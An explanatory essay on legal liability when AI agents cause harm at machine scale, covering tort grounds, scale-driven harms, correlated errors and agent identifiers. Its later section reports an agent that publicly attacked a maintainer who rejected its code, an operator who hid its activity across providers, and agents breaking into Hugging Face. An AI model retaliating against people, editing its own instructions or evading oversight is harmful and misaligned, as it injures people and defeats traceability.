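# Who Is Responsible When an AI Agent Does Harm at Machine Scale

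## The parties, the legal terms and a worked example

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little human involvement. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, place orders and file paperwork. When an agent makes a false claim or brings down someone else's website, liability law determines which person or company the victim can recover the loss from. Courts developed liability rules mostly for harm that people cause at a human pace. An agent can work at machine scale, meaning at a volume or speed that no person or ordinary staff could match. In the United States, liability rules come mainly from tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract and differs in detail from state to state.

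### What an AI agent is

An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to act on. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a school holiday, for which a chatbot would write an itinerary and an agent would book the day camps and zoo trips. An agent consists of an AI model, which is a program that turns inputs into outputs, and tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, through which those outputs take effect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents among the actions agents take.

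Web crawlers and automated trading systems have acted for people for decades. Such a program has a finite list of possible responses, as Desai and Riedl point out, and engineers can analyse its code to find an error. An agent that runs on a large language model (a model trained on huge amounts of text) has no such list. It generates its plan afresh from a probabilistic model, which makes its behaviour harder to predict, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026).

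The word "agent" has an older and different meaning in law. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, agency arises when two persons agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. Because both must be persons, DeMott concluded in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (2006) that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent. She classed it as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine, even when it malfunctions in ways its user never anticipated. DeMott was writing about programs that worked within fixed constraints. The typewriter is a poorer comparison for an AI agent that devises its own steps, but her premise that software is not a person still applies.

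### Why nobody can sue the agent

A defendant must be a legal person, meaning someone or something that can hold rights and owe obligations. Companies are legal persons too, a point settled in English law since the House of Lords decided *Salomon v Salomon* in 1897. But a company's decisions are made by its directors, and a court can hold its officers personally liable for some of what they do. Blycha and colleagues report that no AI system has yet received legal personhood. They attribute the difficulty to enforcement, since a court has no obvious way to impose consequences on software for a broken obligation.

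The practical obstacles are even clearer. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit observes that an agent cannot pay damages or appear in court. If legislators did declare agents to be persons, those without assets of their own would be what *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) calls "judgment-proof", meaning that a victim who won the case would collect nothing. The paper also points out that a company can run many instances of one model at once, and it is unclear which of them would be the person.

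Several American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, and the text in *Idaho Legislation* is in the chapter on who may be a party to a lawsuit. Utah's 2024 act, which appears in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. In April 2026, Tennessee excluded AI, algorithms, software and machines of any type from the meaning of "person" in its state code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

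Part of the motive is liability. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. The article criticises such laws as too categorical, because none has an expiry date or provides for a review of the science. It suggests a clause that would make legislators renew the ban after ten years, but this would still leave the agent out of court until then.

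*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes the opposing case with an agent that raises its own funds, pays for its own servers and has no identifiable owner. If it does harm, the claimant can find no person to hold responsible. The paper's model is maritime law, in which a claimant can sue a ship itself and have the authorities arrest it. The comparison is good but limited, because a ship is worth money and a court can sell it to pay the claimant, while an agent would offer similar security only if it held funds that a court could reach. If a known firm deployed the agent, suing the agent adds a defendant that has no money to pay the claim.

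### The chain of parties

The victim must therefore seek a remedy from the people and companies around the agent. The list below of these parties and what each controls draws on IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore.

| Party | Role | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the AI model | Training data and method, safety tests, limits on the model's output | The tasks that others give the model |
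| System provider | Builds the agent from a model and tools, and supplies it | Standing instructions, choice of tools, access limits, features for human approval | The customer's purposes and data |
| Operator | Sets the agent to work for its own purposes | The job, the agent's permissions, the degree of monitoring | Flaws inside the model or the system |
| User | Gives the agent its instructions from day to day | The wording of requests, approval of proposed steps | The design of the agent |
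| Injured third party | Suffers the harm | Its own precautions, such as website security | Nearly everything else |

Many sources call the operator the "deployer". Other companies may be involved, such as those that supply the tools an agent uses. One party can fill several roles. A developer that sells a finished agent to the public is also a system provider, and a person who runs an agent for private errands is both operator and user.

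The parties in this chain differ in what they control and what they know. The developer has the most influence over the model's general behavior but cannot see most of the jobs the model will do. The operator knows the job in detail but cannot retrain the model. A developer that provides its model over the internet can at least cut off a customer who misuses it, but it loses that power once it releases the model for download.

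Many of these parties have contracts with one another, in which they can agree in advance who will bear which loss. The third party has usually signed nothing with the developer or the system provider, and often nothing with the operator either. It cannot enforce those contracts and is not bound by them, so its claim has to rest on tort law.

### Four grounds of liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care that was owed. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a short guide for members of the US Congress, gives the example of a motorist who causes a fatal collision by looking at a phone instead of the road. A claimant has to prove four things. The first is that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain others. The second is that the defendant breached that duty by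 doing less than a reasonable person would have done. The third is that the breach caused the harm and that harm of that kind was foreseeable, even if the exact way it happened was not. The fourth is that the loss is of a type for which courts award damages.

That last requirement matters whenever the victim has lost only money. Lawfare explains that the general duty of care protects people's bodies and property, while narrower duties govern other kinds of injury. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* urges courts to widen the duty so that victims can recover for economic injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This is a proposal, so a claimant with a purely financial loss cannot assume that a court will accept it.

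Strict liability applies regardless of fault. The defendant must pay even after taking every sensible precaution, provided the claimant proves the facts that trigger the rule. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a newly built reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the reservoir's owner liable for the escape even though he had not been careless himself.

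Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong because of one's relationship to the wrongdoer. The standard case is employment. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making deliveries, the employer must pay, however well it chose and trained the driver. The employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort and was acting within the scope of the job. It is not liable for what lawyers call a "frolic", as when the driver takes the van on a private outing and hits someone.

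Product liability falls on the makers and sellers of defective products. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) describes it as civil liability for injury to the person or property of a buyer or third party, so a bystander can sue as well as a customer. American courts began applying strict liability to these claims in the 1960s, which made them much easier to win. The claimant generally has to prove that the defendant was a commercial seller and sold the product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the defendant was careless. One reason courts have given for strict liability, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that a business is often better placed to bear the cost.

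A claimant can plead several of these grounds in one lawsuit and against different defendants. In principle, the claimant can sue anyone in the chain for negligence. A vicarious liability claim, if it applies at all, would be against the operator, and a product liability claim would be against the system provider and the model developer.

### The refund example

Suppose a claims firm pursues refunds from a small online retailer. A clerk at the firm files 40 refund requests a day. The firm then buys an agent from a system provider, which built it on a developer's model, and the agent files 40,000 requests in one day. Two per cent of them are false, and each false request costs the retailer $50. The volume of requests also takes the retailer's website down for six hours, which costs it another $60,000.

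Two per cent of 40,000 is 800, so the retailer's loss is:

800 × $50 + $60,000 = $100,000

The false requests account for $40,000 of that sum and the outage for the rest. A clerk who made mistakes at the same rate would file fewer than one false request a day on average, costing the retailer about $40.

The claims firm is the operator, the employee who types the instruction is the user, and the retailer is the injured third party. The retailer has lost only money, since nobody is hurt and none of its equipment is broken, so the law is less certain about whether it can recover its loss. The example does not specify why 800 of the requests were false. The model may have misread purchase records, the system provider may have left out a check, or the firm may have given a careless instruction or supplied bad data. Which defendant the retailer would pursue, or whether it would pursue several together,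 depends on the cause.

The example also leaves open how much the speed of the work should matter. On DeMott's reasoning, the agent is the firm's instrument whether it files 40 requests or 40,000. But Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents, through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might fail with software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. Nobody at the claims firm could have read all 40,000 requests before they went out, as a supervisor could with a clerk's 40.

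The question is how volume affects liability. A thousandfold rise in volume might turn conduct that would be harmless if a clerk did it into a wrong. It might shift responsibility along the chain, for instance from the firm that gave the instruction to the company whose model made the same mistake 800 times. Or it might do neither and only increase the amount owed.

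## What volume changes about a harm

The first step in deciding who pays for the retailer's $100,000 loss is to sort the loss by how volume contributed to it. Volume can multiply acts that are each wrongful. The 800 false refund requests are multiplied wrongs, because a clerk who filed just one of them would have cost the retailer the same $50. Volume can also create aggregate harm, which many acts cause together although none of them would be harmful alone. The outage is an aggregate harm, because no single request took the website down. The 39,200 honest requests did far more to overload it than the 800 false ones. Finally, volume can spread a shared fault, a single error in a model or instruction that recurs in every act or copy.

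What a claimant has to show depends on the kind of harm. For multiplied wrongs, the claimant proves one wrong and then counts the rest. A victim of aggregate harm has to explain why an operator should answer for acts that anyone is free to do. If the harms share a fault, the claimant has to find the source of the error, which may lie with the model developer or the system provider instead of the operator. A single loss can involve more than one of these kinds of harm. If the agent misread a date format and made the same false claim 800 times, the retailer has to prove how many false claims there were and trace the error to its source.

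### More of the same, or something different

In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, the law professors McKenna and Hartzog (2026) argue that courts and legislators usually treat scale as more of the same thing and so miss harms that differ in kind. In their terms, "scale is more" when an activity's effects grow with its volume. If one act does harm x, a thousand acts might do 1,000x. "Scale is different" when high volume produces effects that did not exist at low volume. One of their examples is vaccination. A disease stops spreading once enough people are immune, but a population 80% of the way to that threshold has not achieved 80% of the effect.

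Negligence law already deals with "more" through the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under the formula, a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss exceeds the burden of the precaution. More acts mean a larger total loss, so a check that was not worth making at 40 requests a day may be worth making at 40,000. McKenna and Hartzog still class this as "more" because the type of harm is the same and only the legal answer has changed.

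McKenna and Hartzog list four differences that scale can make. It may bring in new victims, create new problems, upset earlier assumptions about costs and benefits, or change which remedies work. The outage in the refund example fits the first two. A clerk's 40 requests could not have caused it, and it affected shoppers who had nothing to do with any refund. A court that examined the requests one at a time would see 39,200 lawful acts and 800 small wrongs, and would miss the outage. McKenna and Hartzog call this a recognition failure, in which lawmakers overlook a harm because each instance looks trivial.

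Some harms could count as either type. McKenna and Hartzog concede this about the flood of online privacy notices, where each choice takes a little more effort and, at some point, the user can no longer choose meaningfully. The outage is ambiguous in the same way, because load on the server rises with every request, yet shoppers may notice nothing until it reaches capacity. For liability, it is easier to ask whether one act alone would give the victim a claim. If not, the victim needs a legal theory under which the acts can be considered together.

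Their criticism of courts also needs qualifying. Much of the evidence consists of judgments and articles that use the word "scale" loosely, which shows vague language more than bad decisions. They also draw on the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who objects to statutes that set a fixed penalty per victim, such as $10,000 for each person wiretapped. Ohm argues that a platform with a billion users is more than a hundred times as powerful and potentially harmful as one with ten million. His complaint about penalties is reasonable, but Congress and the courts have recognised differences in kind several times, in some cases decades ago.

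Judges have even responded to scale by refusing liability, as with the economic loss rule, which generally bars claims for purely financial loss such as the retailer's. McKenna and Hartzog point out that courts usually justify the rule by arguing that, without it, one careless act could expose a business to claims of unlimited size from an unlimited number of people. That justification is weak in the retailer's case because there is one victim and the sum is known.

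### Multiplied wrongs

Multiplied wrongs fit the "more" model well, since the retailer's loss grows in proportion to the number of false requests. Volume changes who has a reason to sue. If all 800 false requests go to one retailer, the $40,000 loss may justify hiring a lawyer. If the agent spreads them across 800 retailers, the total is the same, but each retailer loses only $50 and has little reason to sue. A class action, in which one claimant sues on behalf of many, can combine these losses. McKenna and Hartzog regard it as a remedy for "more", because it adds up the class members' losses and need not consider anyone outside the class.

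Congress faced this kind of problem with telephone marketing. By its own findings, more than 300,000 salespeople were calling more than 18 million Americans every day by 1991. A single unwanted call is too small an annoyance for a lawsuit. Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act that year and singled out calls that depend on machines. Nobody may use an autodialler, or an artificial or prerecorded voice, to call a mobile phone without the recipient's prior consent, except in an emergency. The same rule protects hospital rooms and emergency lines, and a similar one covers prerecorded calls to homes.

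The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act mainly regulates the means of calling at high volume, so a call's legality depends partly on how it was placed. A salesperson who dials a mobile number by hand does not break the autodialler rule, even if the script is the same, though other rules, such as those on do-not-call lists, may apply. Congress also addressed an aggregate harm by barring callers from using an autodialler to tie up two or more lines of a business at once. The Act lets recipients sue for a fixed sum per call, and regulators have extended liability to sellers who hire telemarketers.

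A law that targets a particular machine becomes dated when the machine changes. The Act defines an autodialler by its capacity to store or produce telephone numbers with a random or sequential number generator, and to dial them. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that this definition did not cover a system that merely sent login alerts to stored numbers. An AI agent that works through a customer list would probably escape the definition too, but the Act might still apply to its voice. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial under the Act. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2025, however, trial courts have been free to disagree with the commission's readings.

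AI has made other small wrongs easy to multiply. In June 2025, according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, an air-quality board in Southern California voted seven to five against phasing out gas-powered appliances after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan. The emails came through CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform. When the agency's security staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, residents replied that they had no idea anyone was using their names. The sample does not establish how many of the emails were false or whether they changed the result. But each email sent in a resident's name without permission was a deception in itself, as was each false refund request.

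### Aggregate harm

Aggregate harm is harder for the law to address because each act may be proper. O'Reilly's article uses the term "process shock" for what happens when a system designed for human effort has to absorb submissions at machine scale. One of its examples is Objector, a tool built by a couple in Kent, England, who had spent hundreds of hours trying to oppose a building conversion near their home. Objector checks a planning application against policy and drafts an objection in minutes. The objections are genuine, and English residents are entitled to make them. But planning officers have to read them all, and local governments are preparing for thousands of complex comments per consultation.

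Volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, a widely used piece of open-source software, have the same difficulty with code. Tim Hoffman, a maintainer, explained that AI agents make it easy to generate proposed changes, while a few core developers still have to review them by hand. Most of the proposals are poor, according to O'Reilly's article, but good ones would take time to review too. Matplotlib responded by refusing contributions from AI agents. This is a form of self-help, and it leaves open whether anyone could recover the cost of the extra work in court.

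In two California cases, courts had to decide whether to step in. Both concerned trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone else's movable property, in these cases computer equipment. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge*, the defendant, a company with 22 employees, collected listings from more than a hundred auction sites so that shoppers could search them together. Its software visited eBay about 100,000 times a day. The companies failed to agree on a licence, and eBay blocked 169 internet addresses it believed Bidder's Edge was using. Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by routing its requests through other computers.

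The volume was large by human standards but small for eBay. eBay estimated that Bidder's Edge made at most 1.53% of the requests eBay received, while Bidder's Edge estimated at most 1.11%. eBay claimed damages of between $45,323 and $61,804 over ten months. In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.*, Judge Whyte (2000) found that calculation flawed because it charged Bidder's Edge a proportional share of eBay's running costs without identifying any cost that the visits had added. He also rejected eBay's comparison of the visits to an army of 100,000 robots entering a shop each day. For the comparison to be accurate, he wrote, the robots would have to make up fewer than two in every hundred customers and be invisible to the other customers.

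He still granted a preliminary injunction barring Bidder's Edge from using automated programs on eBay's site without written permission. His main concern was that if Bidder's Edge could continue unchecked, other auction aggregators would be encouraged to copy it, and their combined requests could slow eBay's system, make it unavailable or destroy data. This prediction had some basis, since Bidder's Edge had itself resumed listing eBay's auctions after learning that other aggregators were doing so. The decision was unusual because it restrained one company for the load that many companies might create together.

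Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California decided the other way in a case involving far less traffic. Over 21 months, Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails criticising the company's treatment of its employees, each to as many as 35,000 Intel addresses. He sent at most 210,000 messages in all, about as many as the visits Bidder's Edge made to eBay in two days. Hamidi did not breach any security barrier, and he removed anyone who asked from his list. Intel had no evidence that the messages slowed its computers, but it showed that employees had complained and that technical staff had spent time trying to block the messages.

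The court in *Intel Corp v Hamidi* held, by four votes to three, that sending the messages was not a trespass to chattels. Under California law, the tort requires some injury to the property or to the owner's legal interest in it, and Intel's computers had worked as intended. Intel's losses came from what people read in the messages. The majority compared this to the distress of reading an unpleasant letter, which does not injure the recipient's mailbox. Justice Mosk, dissenting, thought sending the messages was more like entering a private mailroom and dropping unwanted papers on 30,000 desks.

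The two results are consistent if the test is whether the volume interferes with the computers, or threatens to. The majority in *Hamidi* distinguished earlier cases on that basis. In those cases, spammers had filled email providers' storage, and in *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996) an automated dialling program had overloaded a telephone company's system so that some customers could not get a line. The Supreme Court of California read the *eBay* decision as resting partly on the effect that crawling could have if others did the same. The two cases were also at different stages. eBay needed to show only a possibility of irreparable harm to obtain a preliminary injunction, while Intel was defending a permanent one.

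Intel still suffered a real loss, because reading unwanted messages takes time, and with up to 35,000 recipients the total could be considerable. Under *Hamidi*, the sender is not liable for that lost time unless they have committed some other wrong, such as defamation or interference with a contract. The planning officers and the Matplotlib volunteers would have the same problem if they sued for trespass to chattels, because they are overwhelmed but their computers still work.

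The retailer in the refund example has a stronger claim than Intel had, because its website was down for six hours, the kind of impairment that the court found missing in *Hamidi*. The owner of impaired property can recover actual damages for loss of use, so the retailer may be able to use this tort to claim the $60,000 even though nothing was physically broken. The tort would not cover the $40,000 in false refunds or the hours its staff spent on the honest requests. And if 40 claims firms had each sent 1,000 requests on the same day, the retailer would have to show which of them caused the outage. The reasoning in *eBay* would support an injunction ordering the firms to stop, but an injunction would only prevent future harm, not make one firm pay for damage that the others had done.

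### Practical obscurity

Acts that are harmless one by one can also add up to a loss of privacy. The US Supreme Court accepted this in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), after journalists requested a man's FBI criminal record summary, or "rap sheet", under the Freedom of Information Act. Although the arrests and convictions on a rap sheet are generally on public record somewhere, the court held that releasing the summary would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. Finding the same facts without it would have meant searching courthouses and police stations around the country, and that difficulty had given people what the court called "practical obscurity".

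The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to location in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators looking into a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of records from a suspect's mobile phone companies, including 12,898 points showing roughly where he had been. The Court held, five to four, that collecting such records is a search for which the police generally need a warrant. Anyone may notice a person on a public street, and the police had always been able to follow a suspect for a while. But the majority reasoned that, before the digital age, following someone's every movement for a long period was so difficult and expensive that the police rarely attempted it.

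Both decisions recognise that a collection can reveal something its individual items do not, which is the difference in kind that McKenna and Hartzog say lawmakers tend to miss. In each case, the amount of human work required had protected people without any formal rule, until a computer could do the work. McKenna and Hartzog describe a commercial example, in which the data company hiQ used bots to collect public LinkedIn profiles, identified employees who were likely to leave, and sold that information to their employers. Anyone could view the profiles, but few people who updated one would have expected their boss to receive a warning.

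An operator could have an agent assemble a similar file on every customer of a rival, using only public pages. Neither Supreme Court decision would give those customers a claim. *Reporters Committee* concerned an exemption from a disclosure statute, and *Carpenter* concerned the Fourth Amendment, which restrains the government, not private firms. The customers would need a privacy statute or a tort that covers the compilation of public facts, and could cite the two cases only for the general point that compiling such facts can do harm.

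### Shared faults

The refund example assumes an error rate of two per cent, but the same average can conceal very different risks. Suppose first that errors are independent, so that a mistake in one request makes a mistake in the next no more or less likely. With n requests and an error probability of p, the expected number of false ones is np, which gives the 800 in the example. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results stray from the average, is the square root of np(1 − p):

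√(40,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = √784 = 28

On about 95 days in 100, the firm would file between 744 and 856 false requests. The daily cost would stay close to $40,000, so the firm could budget for it and an insurer could price it.

Now suppose there is a 2% chance each day that a single fault makes all 40,000 requests false, and that otherwise they are all correct. The average is still 800 false requests a day, but the retailer loses nothing on 98 days in 100 and $2 million (40,000 × $50) on each of the other two.

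| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of false requests a day | 800 | 800 |
| Standard deviation | 28 | 5,600 |
| Average cost a day | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Days without a false request | Practically none | 98% |
| Likely worst day in a year of 250 working days | About $44,000 | $2 million |

Real agents will fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors in any two requests, running from 0 for independent errors to 1 for a completely shared fault, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is:

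np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 28 to about 560. With 40 requests, the same correlation would raise it only from 0.89 to 1.04. A correlation too weak for a supervisor to notice in one clerk's work can therefore account for most of the risk when an agent does the same job at a thousand times the volume.

The pattern of errors affects how much the victim can collect. A claims firm with $500,000 in the bank could pay for any ordinary day of independent errors, but if a shared fault caused the errors, it could pay only a quarter of the retailer's loss. Larger firms face this risk too. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading company Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

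Shared faults are also cheaper to catch. When errors are independent, checking one request prevents an expected loss of $1 (2% of $50), so the check is worth doing only if it costs less than that. When the only danger is a fault that affects every request, checking the first one before releasing the rest prevents an expected loss of $40,000. Under the Hand formula, a firm that skipped the second check would be much harder to defend. This assumes a reviewer could recognise the fault from one example, which would be easy with a wrong date and harder with a plausible but invented purchase.

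A fault can also extend beyond one operator. Kolt (2026) says in *Superintelligence and Law* that agents for different purposes are likely to run on a small number of underlying models, so a peculiarity of one model can reappear in agents that look unrelated. Kolt is writing about agents that draft and interpret law, but the same problem would arise for claims firms that bought different products built on the same model. If the model misread a certain retailer's receipts, the firms might all send that retailer false requests in the same week without ever having been in contact.

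Volume can also change the harm to individuals. McKenna and Hartzog cite the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman on arbitrary decisions in hiring and lending. A human recruiter who rejects applicants for some irrelevant reason does limited damage, because the next recruiter will have different quirks. But if all employers adopt the same system, an applicant it rejects for an irrelevant reason may not find a job anywhere. The total number of rejections might be no higher than before, but they would fall on the same people every time.

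### Laws written for human limits

One proposed answer to harm by agents is to design them to obey the law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, support this approach but describe it as a minimum. They warn that acts that are harmless when people do them may be harmful when AI systems do them with superhuman speed or scale. Their example is a financial market in which large numbers of sophisticated agents learn to get around rules that regulators wrote to stop manipulation by people. In his own article, Kolt writes that billions of law-abiding agents might make rapid small decisions that are "individually benign but collectively destructive".

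Kolt and colleagues observe that most laws presuppose human capacities and limits, and that lawmakers expected only partial enforcement. Rights rest on the same assumptions. Lawmakers can grant a right to object to a planning application or request a refund without creating much of a burden when exercising it takes an evening, because few people will bother. In the refund example, an agent that obeyed every rule on honest dealing would have filed no false requests and saved the retailer $40,000, but it might still have taken the website down.

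Both papers argue about what could happen, and neither measures how often law-abiding agents do harm. The planning objections and the Matplotlib proposals are better evidence that a large volume of lawful activity can overwhelm the people who have to respond to it, although those cases involve extra work and delay more than losses a court would compensate. Kolt also notes, against his own position, that legal systems have dealt for centuries with corporations and governments, which are also far more powerful than any one person. He calls the legal systems' record "mixed", but the comparison leads to the strongest objection to treating machine scale as a legal problem of its own.

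### A firm with a thousand clerks

A claims firm with 1,000 clerks, each filing 40 requests a day, would also file 40,000 a day. At the same error rate, it would file 800 false ones and cost the retailer the same $40,000. Courts can hold such a firm liable for its employees' wrongs and for its own carelessness without a theory of scale. The objection is that if the law is adequate for the clerks, it should be adequate for software that does the same work.

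This account is largely right about multiplied wrongs. A false request costs $50 whoever files it, and the retailer should not recover more because the firm used a computer. The account is less certain for the outage, where the speed of the requests could matter. A thousand clerks working an eight-hour day would send all 40,000 requests at about 1.4 a second. An agent could send them in ten minutes, at about 67 a second, and a small website might handle the clerks' rate but fail at the agent's. The firm with the clerks also differs internally in ways that affect how likely the harm is and who is responsible for it.

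The clerks can notice a mistake and refuse to continue. Suppose a manager tells them to claim refunds on orders that the retailer has already refunded, and each clerk has only a 1% chance of spotting the problem and reporting it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 will report it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. In practice, employees copy one another and fear for their jobs, so a large workforce does not always prevent repeated wrongdoing. Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees over several years for opening accounts that customers had not authorised. An AI model may also refuse an improper instruction, but if one of a thousand copies accepts it, the others probably will too.

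Employees are also personally liable for torts they commit at work, even when the employer is liable too. A clerk who knowingly files a false claim can be sued, fired or prosecuted. Few victims sue clerks, who can seldom pay a large judgment, and a clerk who reasonably relied on bad data may have done nothing wrong. The threat still gives each clerk a reason to hesitate, but it cannot deter an AI agent.

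Cost is probably the largest difference. If a clerk costs $200 a day, each request costs the firm $5. If the firm earns a $10 fee for every successful refund, it loses money on requests with less than a 50% chance of success, so it has a reason to drop them. If the agent costs five cents a request, the break-even point falls to 0.5%. The firm can then profit from requests that fail 99 times in 100, while the retailer still has to deal with every one. No real firm would hire 1,000 clerks to file such requests. The comparison with the clerks holds the number of requests constant, but the firm files 40,000 because the agent makes them so cheap.

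Both firms can have faults that repeat across many requests, so they differ here only in degree. A thousand clerks who follow the same defective manual will make the same mistake, and companies caused mass errors with printed forms long before they had computers. But clerks also misread the manual in different ways, work from different files and correct one another, so some of their errors are independent. The agent's requests can all share the same instruction, data and process for interpreting them. A victim who finds the same error in all 800 false requests therefore has good reason to look beyond the claims firm to the companies that built the agent and trained its model.

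## Finding out whose agent did it

The retailer in the refund example can't recover anything until it knows whom to sue. It must connect the 40,000 requests to an agent, and the agent to a person or company that a court can reach. A November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), describes the task as determining which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting. These findings can point to different defendants, since identifying the authority usually leads to the operator, while identifying the system leads to the companies that built the agent and trained its model.

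If the search takes too long, the victim can lose the claim. In many American states a person has only one year to sue for defamation, and companies often delete server logs well before that. The operator may also wipe the agent's files, whether to hide something or to save storage.

### Evidence that already exists

American courts allow a claimant to sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then use subpoenas, which are demands backed by a court, to get records from companies that dealt with the defendant. The claimant works backwards from a website's log, which shows the internet address that sent a request. The company that owns the address can name its customer, but that customer may be a hosting company with customers of its own. Each step costs legal fees, and the name found at the end may be false.

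| Evidence | Who has it | What it can show | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | The website where the agent acted | A name, an email address, past logins | The details are false or borrowed |
| Payment records | Banks, hosting companies, model providers | Who paid for the agent or received its proceeds | The card is stolen or prepaid |
| Server logs | The victim and the hosting company | The time, volume and source address of requests | The agent used other people's computers as relays |
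| Signed requests | The victim | Whose cryptographic key signed each request | Most agents sign nothing, and thieves can steal keys |
| The provider's own records | The company that runs the model | The instructions, the agent's output, the customer's account | The operator used several providers, or none |

For the false refunds, the best lead is the payment details, because the claims firm's requests have to state where to send the money. An agent that overloads a website or publishes an insult may not ask for money, so its victim has to start from accounts and logs.

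The company that runs the model may have the fullest record, but most victims cannot count on it to come forward. OpenAI did come forward after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, and five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

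A case from February 2026 shows how far an ordinary victim can get in finding out whose agent harmed them. An account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to Matplotlib on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, recognised that the proposal came from an AI agent and closed it. Willison (2026) reported at the time that the account responded with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own machines.

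Shambaugh describes his search for the owner in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. A reader named Robert Lehmann showed him how to collect the account's public activity. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published its 1,100-word attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was running unattended, but it could not show who owned the software or whether that person had ordered the attack. The agent's own remarks didn't help either, because it wrote in one comment both that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself.

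Shambaugh then asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if necessary. Anyone claiming to be the operator had to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone who controlled the accounts could do both, so Shambaugh could rule out impostors without requiring the real operator to give a name.

In mid-February the operator came forward, still anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the agent a "social experiment" and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. He had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from different providers so that no single provider could see everything it did. A subpoena to any one of them would have produced only part of the record. He also left the agent running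 for six days after the attack.

The operator later deleted the virtual machine and the server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026). He had published the agent's file of standing instructions. It included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, as well as permission for the agent to edit the file. Without the original machine, it is hard to check which lines the operator wrote, and those lines would be central evidence in a negligence claim.

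If Shambaugh had sued, he would probably have needed GitHub's records. Many American courts require a claimant to produce evidence of a valid defamation claim before unmasking an anonymous speaker. Shambaugh called for rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and for platforms to enforce those rules.

### What an identifier contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed early proposal for such rules. Some months earlier, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had suggested unique identifiers that would link an action to an agent, its user, its developer and the company deploying it. Chan and colleagues worked out what an ID would have to contain and who should see it. One of their analogies is an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and lets an inspector look up its maintenance history.

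The proposed ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and attributes that might include the name of the company running the system, its safety test results and any earlier incidents. Each ID belongs to an instance, roughly one chat session or one run of an agent, rather than to the model, because instances of the same model can behave very differently. Their users may give them different instructions, or an attacker may hijack one.

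*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) states the uniqueness condition formally. If id(x) is the identifier of agent x, then:

id(x₁) ≠ id(x₂) whenever x₁ and x₂ are different agents

A model hash is a short fingerprint computed from the numbers that make up a model. It does not meet this condition because all agents built on one release have the same hash. The paper calls it a partial identifier, but it can still help a claimant. If several claims firms sent the retailer false requests, unique identifiers would distinguish the firms, while a shared model hash would suggest a fault in the model they all used.

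Agents can also start other agents. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells one instance to run an influence campaign, and the instance creates many descendants, each assigned one person to persuade. If every descendant's ID links back to the original, an investigator who catches one can find the source. At machine scale, this link may be the most valuable attribute of an ID, because a victim may see only one copy out of thousands.

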